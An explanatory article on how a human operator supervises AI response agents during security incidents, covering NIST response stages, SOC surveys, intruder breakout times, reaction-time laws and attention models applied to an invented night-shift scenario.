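# Human control of AI-assisted incident response under time pressure

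## What an operator does during an AI-assisted incident

Incident response means detecting a problem in an organisation's computer systems, stopping the damage and restoring normal service. The cause may be a cyberattack, a software fault that takes a service down, or an AI system that misbehaves. Responders have long used software that searches logs and raises alarms. Many now also use AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools to carry out many steps without instruction at each one. The operator is the security analyst or on-call engineer on duty who monitors the response and may intervene, and a growing part of the job is supervising work done faster than anyone can read it.

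### Incidents and the stages of response

The standard American guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system. An incident is an occurrence that harms, or is about to harm, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. A login at three in the morning is an event, but whether it is also an incident depends on who typed the password, which takes work to find out. Software teams use "incident" more loosely for any serious outage, whether or not an attacker caused it.

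NIST's 2012 edition drew incident response as a circle of four phases, which suited a time when a separate team dealt with a rare, narrow problem in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work over six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation that goes on all year. The response itself consists of the other three:

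- **Detect.** Tools collect events and filter them down to a number that people can look at. Someone then decides whether what remains meets the criteria for an incident and declares one.
- **Respond.** Triage comes first: the team verifies the report and estimates how severe and urgent it is. Analysis reconstructs what happened, in what order and from what cause, and preserves the evidence. Containment stops the incident from spreading, for instance by isolating a machine or suspending an account. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind.
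- **Recover.** The team restores systems from clean backups or rebuilds them, and confirms that they work.

These steps overlap in practice. A team may isolate one machine while still investigating five others. It may also leave an intruder alone for a while to learn more, which risks giving the intruder time to spread.

Nelson and colleagues say that organisations should let responders choose and carry out containment by hand, either instead of automatic measures or alongside them. They advise organisations only to consider automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. An organisation could therefore follow their guidance without automatic containment, but not without the manual option.

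### Who is on duty

A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, is usually small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), from the training company SANS Institute, found that 79% of SOCs run around the clock and that the most common size for a fully staffed one is two to ten people. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, so a team of ten can have about two people on at night if nobody is absent. Many organisations pay outside firms for night cover instead. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) describes firms that take over off-hours monitoring or do a first round of triage and pass the rest to the organisation's own team.

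The operator does not have the authority to take every action an incident may require. The organisation's leadership may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service, and the owners of an affected system often know best what to restore first.

In software operations, the equivalent is the on-call engineer. A monitoring system pages the engineer when a service slows down or fails. The engineer checks error rates and recent changes, then typically restarts something, rolls back a release or moves traffic elsewhere. There is little survey evidence on software operations, but Crowley reports that only 24% of SOCs share integrated dashboards and workflows with the IT or network operations team, so security and operations staff will often work on the same incident using separate dashboards.

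### What the AI does, and how widely

Security operations centers (SOCs) automated some actions before language models existed. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layers. One system collects logs from everywhere and matches them against rules. Another watches individual computers and can isolate them. A third runs playbooks, which are if-then procedures written in advance, and can block an address or revoke a user's access with little human input. Playbooks work poorly against attacks their writers did not foresee. A language model can read messy material and choose its next query based on the last answer, so an agent can do the reasoning between the alert and the action that a person used to do.

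At triage, AI sorts and groups alerts, and closes some before a person sees them. The next step is gathering evidence, where the use of AI has grown. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that incident investigation was the most common use of AI, at 47%, whereas anomaly detection had led a year earlier. Respondents used generative AI most often to analyse logs (56%), and also to write incident reports (40%) and summarise security issues (35%). The last two steps are proposing a containment action and carrying it out. Automated incident response was reported by 39%, though that figure probably includes both agents that choose an action and older playbooks that only run one. Among those who use AI, 7% called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning that it runs with very little oversight.

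About 37% of respondents trusted AI decisions in incident response without human involvement, while only 30% trusted AI to confirm that a threat was real. One would expect the first figure to be lower, since response depends on confirmation. This inconsistency should worry anyone who plans to remove the human operator.

Headline AI adoption figures for 2026 differ because the surveys asked different questions. Crowley found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine learning, 36% as a defined part of SOC operations and 43% outside any defined workflow. In the SANS Institute (2026) survey of 536 practitioners, written up by Bromiley, 78% said they use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year before. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 people for its workforce study and found that 28% of organisations had integrated AI tools into security operations. Across the surveys, about four in five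 practitioners use AI, and about a third work in an organisation that has decided how to use it. Neither SANS nor ISC2 is neutral, since both sell training or certification. Fourteen technology companies also sponsored the survey Bromiley wrote up, and Bromiley works for a security firm. Still, sellers of AI tools would have little reason to seek the finding that most use is shallow or informal.

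ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) supports the second half of the common claim that AI moves an operator's effort from gathering evidence to verifying it. In May 2026, ISC2 asked 856 professionals who use AI at work how their time had shifted over the past year. Of these, 65% spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% spent more time reviewing or validating AI output. But only 35% did less hands-on work, while 32% did more and 33% saw no change. For many respondents, the checking seems to have added to their existing work. They reported only the direction of change, from memory, so the survey doesn't show how many hours shifted.

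In the same survey, 24% said their employer often or very often expects them to act on AI security output without fully understanding how the system produced it. Half said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an AI-recommended action turns out wrong. Of those whose stress had risen because of AI, 74% spent more time validating output, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. The extra checking may cause the stress, or poor tools may cause both.

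### The night-shift example

In an invented example, an operator sits alone in front of four displays at 02:40. The identity display shows who has logged in and from where. The endpoint display shows laptops and servers, and the network display shows the connections between them. The fourth display shows the team chat, where the operator can wake colleagues and where eight response agents post their findings. Each agent follows one lead at a time, gathers evidence, writes a short finding and proposes a containment action.

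An intruder has stolen a finance employee's password. Within minutes, sessions have opened under that account on a second laptop, a file server and the company's payments server. Isolating the laptop would disrupt very little, but isolating the payments server would stop the night's payments. If the sessions turn out to be legitimate, the operator will have caused an unnecessary outage.

### Supervisory control

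The operator in this example does little directly on the network. This is supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring automated systems that do the work themselves, and intervening when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, traces it to space flight. Signals to a distant craft take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set the goals and systems on board make the moment-to-moment decisions. Incident response has a similar delay. The signals arrive almost immediately, but a person needs time to read what eight agents did in the last ten seconds.

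Sheridan's supervisor has five functions, which look like this on the night shift:

1. **Plan.** Decide what matters most, for example that payments keep running and that the intruder never reaches the system that stores everyone's passwords.
2. **Instruct** (Sheridan's word is "teach"). Turn the plan into orders and limits: agents may isolate laptops, and must ask before they touch a server.
3. **Monitor.** Divide attention among the displays and look for anything that departs from the plan.
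4. **Intervene.** Stop an agent, give it new orders, or isolate the machine by hand.
5. **Learn.** Work out afterwards which findings held up, and change the next plan accordingly.

The operator's functions form nested loops. Monitoring mostly leads to more monitoring, an intervention usually sends the operator back to instruct the system again, and learning informs the next round of planning. When a decision is due within seconds, the operator has time only for the innermost loop, monitoring, so the planning and most of the instructing have to be finished before the alert arrives.

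How far an automated system may go before it needs a person is a separate choice, for which Sheridan set out ten levels. At one level, the computer acts only if the operator approves, which is now commonly called having a human *in* the loop. At the next, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, so the human is *on* the loop. Beyond that, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, only on request, or not at all, and the human is *out of* the loop. One incident can involve all three. On the night shift, an agent might isolate laptops and report it later, suspend the stolen account unless the operator vetoes it within 30 seconds, and wait for approval before it cuts off the payments server.

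Operators with the formal power to stop an automated system may not use it in time. In both Gulf wars, crews ran the Patriot air-defence missile system in a fully automatic mode with operators monitoring. It intercepted ballistic missiles, but it also fired on friendly forces in what Hawley and colleagues call an unacceptable number of cases, because it had misclassified them.

### Situation awareness and workload

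To use a veto well, the operator must know what is happening. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. On the night shift, the first level is seeing that the finance account has a session on the payments server. The second is understanding that the account's owner is asleep and somebody else is moving from machine to machine. The third is expecting the password store to be next. An agent's summary tends to supply the second level for the operator, which saves time when the summary is right. But an operator who never looked at the logins has little evidence for noticing when the summary is wrong.

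Workload is the share of an operator's mental capacity that the current tasks take up, and too much or too little of it does harm. Designers usually look for overload. Underload can be worse, according to Hawley and colleagues, who cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a quiet source of information for more than about half an hour. An operator on a night shift can face both problems if nothing happens for four hours and then eight agents report at once. The kind of tasks left to the operator also matters. If designers automate whatever they can and give people the rest, the remaining tasks may not make a coherent job. The operator then never forms a working picture of the system and is poorly placed to take over when it fails.

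### Why so much of the evidence comes from elsewhere

Few researchers have run controlled experiments on people who supervise AI agents during an attack. Real incidents do not repeat, and organisations seldom let outsiders observe them. Cockpits, control rooms, cars and drone stations have had automation for much longer. Their simulators let experimenters show many people the same failure and time each reaction, and fatal accidents gave governments and manufacturers a reason to fund this research. SOC analysts have the same basic perception and memory as the people in those studies, so findings about the limits of attention should carry over fairly well. Exact numbers, such as how many drones one person can handle, are less reliable guides because they depend on the task.

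The largest difference between AI agents and older automated systems is the work they do. Most of the older systems held a course or followed rules, while agents now solve problems in unfamiliar situations. Hawley and colleagues could still treat that kind of problem-solving as the operator's job, and they quoted a 1997 judgement that the automation of decision-making and planning "remains rare". An agent's mistakes can also be harder to see than an autopilot's, which tend to show as a deviation from the set course, because an agent can produce a well-written account of something that did not happen.

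An attacker also adapts, unlike weather or a chemical reaction, and may plant false traces or set off alarms to keep the operator busy. The operator most needs to know how many machines are compromised, but no display shows the true number in the way that an altimeter shows altitude. Nelson and colleagues count estimating an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of a response.

Flight crews train for a particular aircraft that stays much the same for years, whereas an AI agent may behave differently after its next model update. Many people who rely on an agent also do so outside any procedure their team has agreed on.

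If an agent isolates a laptop by mistake, defenders can reconnect it to the network in minutes, whereas a missile cannot be recalled. When an action is that easy to undo, the case for asking a person first may be weaker than the older experiments suggest.

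## How much time the human has

An operator controls an incident only if a decision takes effect before the damage becomes hard to undo. Six delays use up that time: the system detects something, the person notices the alert, understands it, decides and acts, and then the action takes effect. If $T$ is the time from the intruder's first access to harm that is hard to reverse, the operator is in time when

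$$t_{detect} + t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{decide} + t_{act} + t_{effect} < T$$

Detection and isolation times depend mostly on the machines, and the operator has only the time that remains. Suppose an intruder needs 29 minutes, detection takes 10 and isolating a machine takes one. The operator then has 18 minutes. If detection takes 28 minutes, the operator has none.

$T$ also differs between systems in a single incident. On the night shift, an intruder who reaches a second laptop does little lasting harm, because defenders can reconnect or rebuild it. If the intruder copies the store of everyone's passwords, defenders cannot undo the copying, and the organisation has to change every password. A single deadline for the whole incident would be too strict for the laptop or too loose for the password store.

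### How fast intruders spread

Security firms most often quote breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. It was 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the change from 2024 to 2025 as a 65% increase in speed, which is a 40% cut in time.

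CrowdStrike sells security software and collects this data while hunting for intruders on its customers' systems. According to Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026), the 29-minute average breakout time covers only incidents in which CrowdStrike saw the intruder move to a second machine. It excludes intrusions that defenders stop on the first machine and those in which the thief takes what is there and leaves. It also doesn't measure how many intruders spread. A few slow intrusions can pull an average up, so the typical case may be faster.

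A second vendor, ReliaQuest, gets a similar average from a different set of customers. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) reports an average of 34 minutes for 2025, based on thousands of incidents, with a fastest breakout of four minutes and a fastest data theft of six. The two averages support each other to some extent. The extremes are much less stable because they depend on which unusual cases a firm sees. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the fastest cases seen by another response team, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, took 72 minutes from first access to data theft. That is twelve times ReliaQuest's figure for what appears to be the same measure. All these firms sell a remedy for slow response, and none works from a random sample of organisations.

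Other published short times measure something else. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found a median of 22 seconds in 2025 between one criminal group breaking in and a second group taking over the access, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The finding draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, according to ITmedia's *「90日間ログ保持」はもう古い* (2026). The hand-off became so short partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance, so the figure doesn't show that a defender has 22 seconds. Elastic, also a security vendor, found that intruders used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a computer, but that average comes from only 27 cases, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026).

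Not all of this speed can be credited to AI. CrowdStrike did not attribute the 27-second record to AI, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, later called it "human speed with better tools". The figures in the 2026 reports also describe intrusions from 2025, and the newer evidence on AI agents consists of individual cases. Columbus describes an agent that Amazon caught on a decoy system in July 2026. It completed an attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, with 94 logged events, and could respond to what it found in under half a second. In another case, an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation switched tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt. It took another 17 minutes to pull five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins.

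Both attacks took longer from start to finish than the fastest breakout on record. The agents shorten the time between steps instead. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that an AI agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person issues dozens. That is one command every 2.4 seconds, so an operator who tries to follow the attack command by command will fall behind almost at once, even with a quarter of an hour to respond to the attack as a whole.

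CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time, though its executives have not agreed on a replacement. For an operator, the larger problem with the measure is that it tracks when an intruder spreads, which may not be when lasting harm occurs. In CrowdStrike's timeline of one intrusion at an American law firm, an employee let the intruder into a workstation at time zero. At 2:44 (minutes and seconds) the intruder ran a file-transfer tool, which the firewall blocked, and ten seconds later the intruder had opened Google Drive instead. Copying to it began at 4:03 and continued until almost 86 minutes in, and CrowdStrike's hunters detected the activity before the copying was complete. Someone had to act within four minutes to prevent any loss, but there may have been far longer to prevent most of it, so an operator who has missed the first deadline should still act.

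### What the machines leave over

For years CrowdStrike recommended that defenders detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in 60. The 60 minutes for the remedy alone is twice the current average breakout time, and Meyers told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead".

Measurements of each delay in a single attack are rare. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit whose volunteers look for software flaws, published some after an AI agent attacked it in September 2026. Columbus reports that DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding, and nine more hours to contain it. DIVD said the agent had gained full control of the ticketing system "in seconds", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026).

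The 19-minute figure is doubtful, because the attack took place on 21 September and Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* says DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September. The 19 minutes may be measured from a later step of the attack. The other two figures are easier to believe, because the volunteers had to assemble in person and spent part of the 19 hours working out a containment plan. A staffed SOC would respond faster. Still, if the figures are roughly right, nearly all of the delay came after detection, and a faster detector would have saved DIVD very little time.

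Feminella and Keyes say that ReliaQuest's automation cuts average containment time to four minutes, but they make this claim on a page promoting the product. Four minutes is also the fastest breakout time in the same report. If the figure is accurate, the automation would contain a typical intruder well before breakout. But because four minutes is an average, some containments take longer and would come too late to stop some of the fastest intruders.

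### From the alert to the keypress

The four delays in the middle come from the person. The psychologist Neville Moray reviewed the relevant experiments for the US Navy in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (1980) and concluded that for practical purposes an operator is a "single channel" of limited capacity. The operator processes one input or output at a time, however little information it holds, and has a maximum speed even when only one thing needs attention. An alert that arrives while the operator is reading something else has to wait, and finding it among the displays adds a further delay.

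The simplest part of the operator's work to describe mathematically is choice reaction time, the time a person takes to give the right response when several signals are possible and each has its own response. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that it grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. For $n$ equally likely signals, the Hick-Hyman law is

$$RT = a + b \log_2 n$$

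Here $a$ is the time to see a signal and respond when there is no choice to make, and $b$ is the extra time for each doubling of the number of options. (Hick used $n + 1$ instead of $n$ to count the possibility that no signal comes.) Quadrupling the options from two to eight therefore triples the second term, from $b$ to $3b$.

When some signals are likelier than others, the logarithm gives way to the average information per signal:

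$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}, \qquad RT = a + bH$$

With eight equally likely signals, $H$ is 3 bits. If one of the eight comes up 90% of the time and the rest share the remainder equally, $H$ falls to about 0.75 bits, and the average response speeds up because people respond faster to the common signal. They respond more slowly than usual to a rare signal and are more likely to give the common response by mistake. This is a problem in incident response, where the rare signal is often the one that matters.

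The Hick-Hyman law is more useful for laying out buttons than for estimating how long an incident will take. Hick's and Hyman's subjects had learned in advance which response went with which signal, whereas an operator usually spends most of the time finding out which signal has arrived. Moray quotes a similar warning about laboratory work in general from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who says that the experimenter sets a clear goal and the stakes are low, while a real operator often has to infer the detailed goals and mistakes can have serious consequences.

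Laboratory experiments have also found that when two signals arrive in quick succession, people respond to the first at about their normal speed but respond late to the second. The closer together the signals are, the longer the delay, which psychologists call the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that a person can perceive the second signal while still deciding about the first, but cannot start the second decision until the first is finished. If the first decision ends at time $D$, and the second signal arrives at time $s$ and takes $p$ to perceive, the second decision waits for $D - s - p$, or not at all if that is negative.

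In the laboratory these waits last fractions of a second, which would hardly matter on the night shift, but longer decisions cause longer waits. If the operator is 20 seconds into judging one agent's finding when another agent asks for a veto, the second request waits until the first judgement is finished. This is an analogy, because an operator can stop reading partway through, while laboratory subjects apparently can't interrupt their choice of a response. But an operator who stops may have to read the first finding again. Moray notes that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, and generally no more than three when new items keep replacing old ones.

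### Deciding sooner or deciding better

There is no fixed amount of time that an operator should take to understand an incident, because people can trade accuracy for speed. An operator who isolates the payments server on the first odd login will act early and often be wrong. Waiting for more evidence makes the decision more accurate, but only up to a point, which Moray explains by saying that people forget early evidence while they gather more. There should therefore be a best time to decide, with decisions made earlier or later being worse, and two 1979 studies that Moray cites suggest this is true.

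In the research Moray summarises, people tend to wait past that moment. They ask for too much information when evidence arrives piece by piece, don't make full use of what they have, and give too much weight to what they saw first. With enough practice they come surprisingly close to the best possible performance, but a team that has two serious intrusions a year gets little practice from real ones.

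How much evidence an operator needs before isolating a machine should depend on the harm of isolating it by mistake and the harm of leaving it connected if it is compromised. If one stolen account triggers alerts on both a laptop and a payments server, the operator can reasonably isolate the laptop on suspicion, because a mistake there does little harm. Isolating the server should require more evidence, but gathering it takes time the operator may not have.

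### Drivers and pilots

Drivers of partly automated cars face the closest everyday equivalent of this problem. The car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then sounds an alert for the driver to take over. Experimenters measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first braking or steering. It is typically a few seconds, but varies greatly with the urgency of the situation and with what the driver was doing beforehand, since a driver looking at a phone must first look back at the road.

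A takeover time is a lower bound on the time a driver needs, because the measurement stops when the driver touches the controls, and a driver can brake before understanding what the car failed to detect. Takeover times also understate the time an operator needs, because a driver can see the hazard just by looking up, while an operator sees a line of text about a login.

Aviation comes closer to a worked solution. Airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and first warns the crew about traffic. If the aircraft keep converging, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The designers assumed that a pilot takes a few seconds to respond, and less for a follow-up instruction because the pilot is already on the controls. The equipment in effect works through the six-delay sum backwards from the collision, so that it issues the advisory early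 enough for the pilot to respond and the aircraft to climb or descend.

The pilot can respond this quickly because there is almost nothing left to decide. The advisory gives the direction, and the crew have trained to follow it without working out where the other aircraft will be. The short response time depends on that preparation, so teams shouldn't expect it from an operator who has to judge whether an agent's finding is true. Even in the cockpit, a conflicting instruction can cause the procedure to fail, as it did in the Überlingen collision of 2002. A security team that wants responses within seconds needs to prepare alerts as narrow as an advisory, and most alerts from an AI agent are much broader.

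### Recognising a familiar pattern

Experts can make good decisions under pressure even when nobody has narrowed the options for them. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how they do this, starting with fire crew commanders. They mostly recognized a fire as a certain kind and so knew what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what usually works. Klein had expected them to compare a few options, but they mostly didn't compare any. Instead, the commander imagined carrying out the usual action in that building. If it seemed to work, the crew did it. If it didn't, the commander adjusted the plan or went on to the next one that came to mind.

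Klein calls this the recognition-primed decision. It is fast because the expert looks for an action that is good enough rather than the best one. An experienced analyst who sees a program encrypting hundreds of files a minute recognizes it as ransomware and isolates the machine without weighing alternatives. Understanding and deciding happen almost together, which removes much of the delay in the middle of the time budget.

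The method depends on recognising the right pattern. When a new situation resembles an old one, people may respond as they did before, just as quickly and confidently. They can catch the mistake by checking whether events match what the pattern led them to expect. If a fire does not respond to water as expected, for example, it is probably a different kind of fire. Under time pressure, that check is easy to skip. Similarly, according to Moray's review, practised behaviour relies on an internal model of the system and can produce only practised responses. When something abnormal interrupts it, conscious thought takes over. People can then invent an action nobody has used before, but they are limited by the memory and speed of conscious thought.

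Intruders are harder to recognize when they behave like ordinary users. Many log in with valid accounts and use the same tools as administrators. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. A finance account active on the payments server late at night looks like month-end work, and an operator who has closed twenty such alerts for that reason will tend to close one caused by an intruder too.

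AI attackers may also be messier than the familiar patterns suggest. DIVD described its intruder, an AI agent, as loud and "very very messy". The agent's password guessing interfered with its own simultaneous attempt to intercept traffic. An analyst used to competent human intruders could mistake this for a clumsy amateur or two separate attackers, and estimate the remaining time from the wrong pattern.

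### The night shift in four windows

How much of this fits into an incident depends on the time between an alert appearing on the display and the last moment when a command would still help. The table covers three kinds of decision for the operator at 02:40. Its values are assumptions for the example, and a team can replace them with its own by timing its operators in drills.

| Delay | Prepared veto | Choice between prepared options | Diagnosis |
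|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| Understand | 3 s | 60 s | 15 min |
| Decide | 1 s | 20 s | 2 min |
| Act | 1 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| Total | 7 s | 1 min 40 s | 18 min |

The boundaries of the four windows below are also estimates. The range of times worth planning for, from under half a minute to about half an hour, comes from measured attacks. We used judgement to decide where one kind of human decision gives way to the next, and a slow tool or a tired operator would move every boundary later.

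**In under 2 seconds, the operator can do nothing useful.** An agent that responds in half a second can take four steps in 2 seconds. A person waiting for one known signal could press a button by reflex, but would not have time to read the alert. If the intruder's next command will copy the password store, only a machine can block it in time. Moray observes that designers have generally either kept processes slow enough for people or automated control of the fast ones, and actions this fast should be handled the same way.

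**From 2 to 30 seconds, the operator can use a prepared veto**, which stops an action for a reason they already have in mind. Suppose an agent announces that it will suspend the finance account in 30 seconds. The operator can stop it if the finance team has already told them about a late payment run, but they don't have time to check whether the agent read the logs correctly. At 7 seconds per decision, the operator has ample time for one veto. If all eight agents make such an announcement at once, the operator finishes the fourth decision at 28 seconds and would finish the fifth at 35, so half of the actions go ahead without review. The record 27-second breakout falls in this window, and detection uses some of those 27 seconds.

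**With 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the operator can choose between prepared options.** For the payments server, the options might be to block only the finance account, to cut the server off from the office network but keep its link to the bank, or to isolate it completely. The operator has time to check one or two facts that would help them choose, such as whether the intruder's session has administrator rights, but not to devise a fourth option. The four-minute breakout and the law firm's intruder both fall in this range, as does an intruder whom CrowdStrike (2026) saw go from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

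**With more than 10 minutes, the operator can make a real diagnosis.** They can put the sessions in order, look for an innocent explanation, phone the account's owner and ask a colleague to check the reasoning. If the intruder takes the average 29 minutes, the 18 minutes in the table leave 11 for detection and for the action to take effect. If detection took 19 minutes, the time DIVD reported, the diagnosis would come too late.

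The time available for a decision can change during an incident. Isolating the second laptop takes seconds, causes little disruption and may cut the intruder's route to the payments server. If it does, the operator has time to investigate before deciding about the server, rather than only enough time to pick from a list. An operator who spends the first minutes trying to understand everything loses that chance and will probably have to decide about the server with less time and not much more knowledge.

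## How attention is split across screens

How quickly an operator notices an alert depends mainly on where they are looking when it appears. People can read text only at the centre of their vision. Moray imagines a control console about 120 degrees wide as seen from the chair, and says that the only useful information people get from peripheral vision is how fast something is changing. The operator on the night shift therefore has to read the four displays one after another.

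### Senders' dials

In the 1960s the human factors researcher John Senders worked out how often a person should have to look at a moving dial to keep track of it. He borrowed a result from signal theory. If a signal contains no frequency above $W$ cycles per second, then $2W$ evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct it, while fewer readings would fit several different curves. An ideal observer should therefore glance at the dial at a rate of

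$$GR = 2W$$

An observer needs to look at a needle with $W = 0.1$ every five seconds, and twice as often if the needle moves twice as fast. An observer who can also judge the needle's speed at each glance needs to look only half as often.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a limit. Their glance rates almost perfectly fitted the line $GR = 0.05 + 2.44W$, which is fairly close to the theory. In later experiments, five other students watched six dials, two of them very slow, and the line became much flatter, at $GR = 0.18 + 0.61W$. The students still looked more often at faster dials, but they looked at the slow dials more often than the theory requires and at the fast ones less often. Senders thought the students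 might be forgetting where the slow needles had been.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos, and the fitted lines were close to the original, with slopes between 0.61 and 0.68. At those rates, a student looks at the slowest dial about once every four and a half seconds, while the theoretical rate is once every 17 seconds. The student looks at the fastest dial once every two seconds, about half the theoretical rate.

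The students caught only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. They looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theory requires but still missed most of its crossings, probably because $2W$ is the number of looks needed to redraw the needle's path. To press the key within half a second of a crossing, the students had to be looking at nearly the right moment.

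An operator's job is closer to the students' task than to redrawing a curve. The identity display may show one important login in an hour. Its information changes so slowly that an operator who followed the theory would hardly look at it, yet that login may need an immediate response.

The eye tracker also showed that the students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its needle was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, so they were not looking on a fixed timetable. Operators presumably also go back sooner to a laptop that has just started an odd program than to the others, but only if they noticed the program.

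According to Moray, people need hours of practice before they look at the dials in the pattern Senders found. Beginners may go round them clockwise. Practised observers are also largely unaware of where they look, and Senders found that pilots' eye movements fitted the theory better than the pilots' own descriptions did. A team will therefore learn little by asking its operators which display they neglect. It would do better to record their eye movements in a drill, or at least to log which window is open.

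### Adding importance, brightness and distance

Senders' dials all mattered equally, which is rarely true in an incident. Eisma and colleagues describe a later model by Jaime Carbonell that adds importance. Every look at one instrument postpones a look at the others, and the risk of leaving instrument $i$ alone is

$$R_i = C_i \, p_i(t_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is the harm from missing a crossing and $p_i(t_i)$ is the probability that one has happened in the $t_i$ seconds since the last look. The best instrument to look at next is the one with the highest risk. Under this rule even a very slow display gets a look eventually, and sooner if missing an event there would be very harmful.

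Real eyes also go to whatever is bright and nearby. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues combined all these influences in a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates pilots and their cockpits. The attraction of an area of interest is

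$$P = s \cdot S - ef \cdot EF + ex \cdot EX + v \cdot V$$

The capital letters describe the display and the small letters are the weights that an operator gives to each property:

- $S$, salience, is how strongly an event catches the eye. In MIDAS a flashing signal scores highest and a change with no increase in brightness scores lowest.
- $EF$, effort, is the work of moving the eyes and head. MIDAS divides the angle from the current point of gaze by 90 degrees and stops at 1. This is the only term that reduces attraction.
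- $EX$, expectancy, is how often the operator expects something new. Modellers use the rate of events for it, so it does the same job as Senders' $W$.
- $V$, value, is how much the information matters to the operator's tasks. MIDAS multiplies the importance of each task by the relevance of the display to it, and adds up the results.

The sum is a score rather than a probability, so each display's share of looks is its score divided by the total for all displays.

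For the operator at 02:40, suppose that all four weights are 1 and that each display scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 on each property. (Gore and colleagues score expectancy and value in nearly the same steps.) The operator sits facing the team chat, with the endpoint and network displays 30 degrees to either side and the identity display 60 degrees away. The identity display has the highest value because the first sign of the intruder reaching the password store would be a login there. The chat has the lowest value, assuming that most of its messages repeat what the other displays show.

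| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team chat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 39% |
| Endpoint | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 28% |
| Network | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 22% |
| Identity | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 11% |

The operator neglects the identity display, although it matters most. If only expectancy and value counted, each display would score 1.33 and get 25% of the looks. The identity display gets 11% only because it is far away and nothing on it moves or lights up, neither of which is related to the intruder.

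If we score the chat at full value, the identity display's share of attention falls to 10%. Training might persuade the operator to give value twice the weight of the other properties, which would raise the identity display's share to 19%, still the lowest of the four.

SEEV predicts which display will be neglected better than it predicts the exact percentage of attention each display gets. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues compared the predictions of an extended version with how often pilots missed unexpected events in 25 simulator studies (*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, 2009). The predicted and actual miss rates correlated at 0.73, so the model explained about half of the variation.

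### The wait for the next look

If an operator looks at a display every $T$ seconds and a change can happen at any moment in between, the wait is anywhere from zero to $T$. The average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T - x)\,dx = \frac{T}{2}$$

where $x$ is how long after the last look the change happens.

Irregular looking makes the average worse, because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If the gaps have mean $T$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average wait is

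$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2T}$$

Suppose each look on the night shift lasts six seconds. The operator looks at the identity display once in every nine looks. If those visits are perfectly regular, the operator returns to it every 54 seconds and notices a change there after 27 seconds on average. If the operator instead picked each look at random, with the shares in the table, the average would be about 50 seconds. Even with regular visits, a 30-second veto that appeared only on the identity display would expire before the operator looked in 44% of cases.

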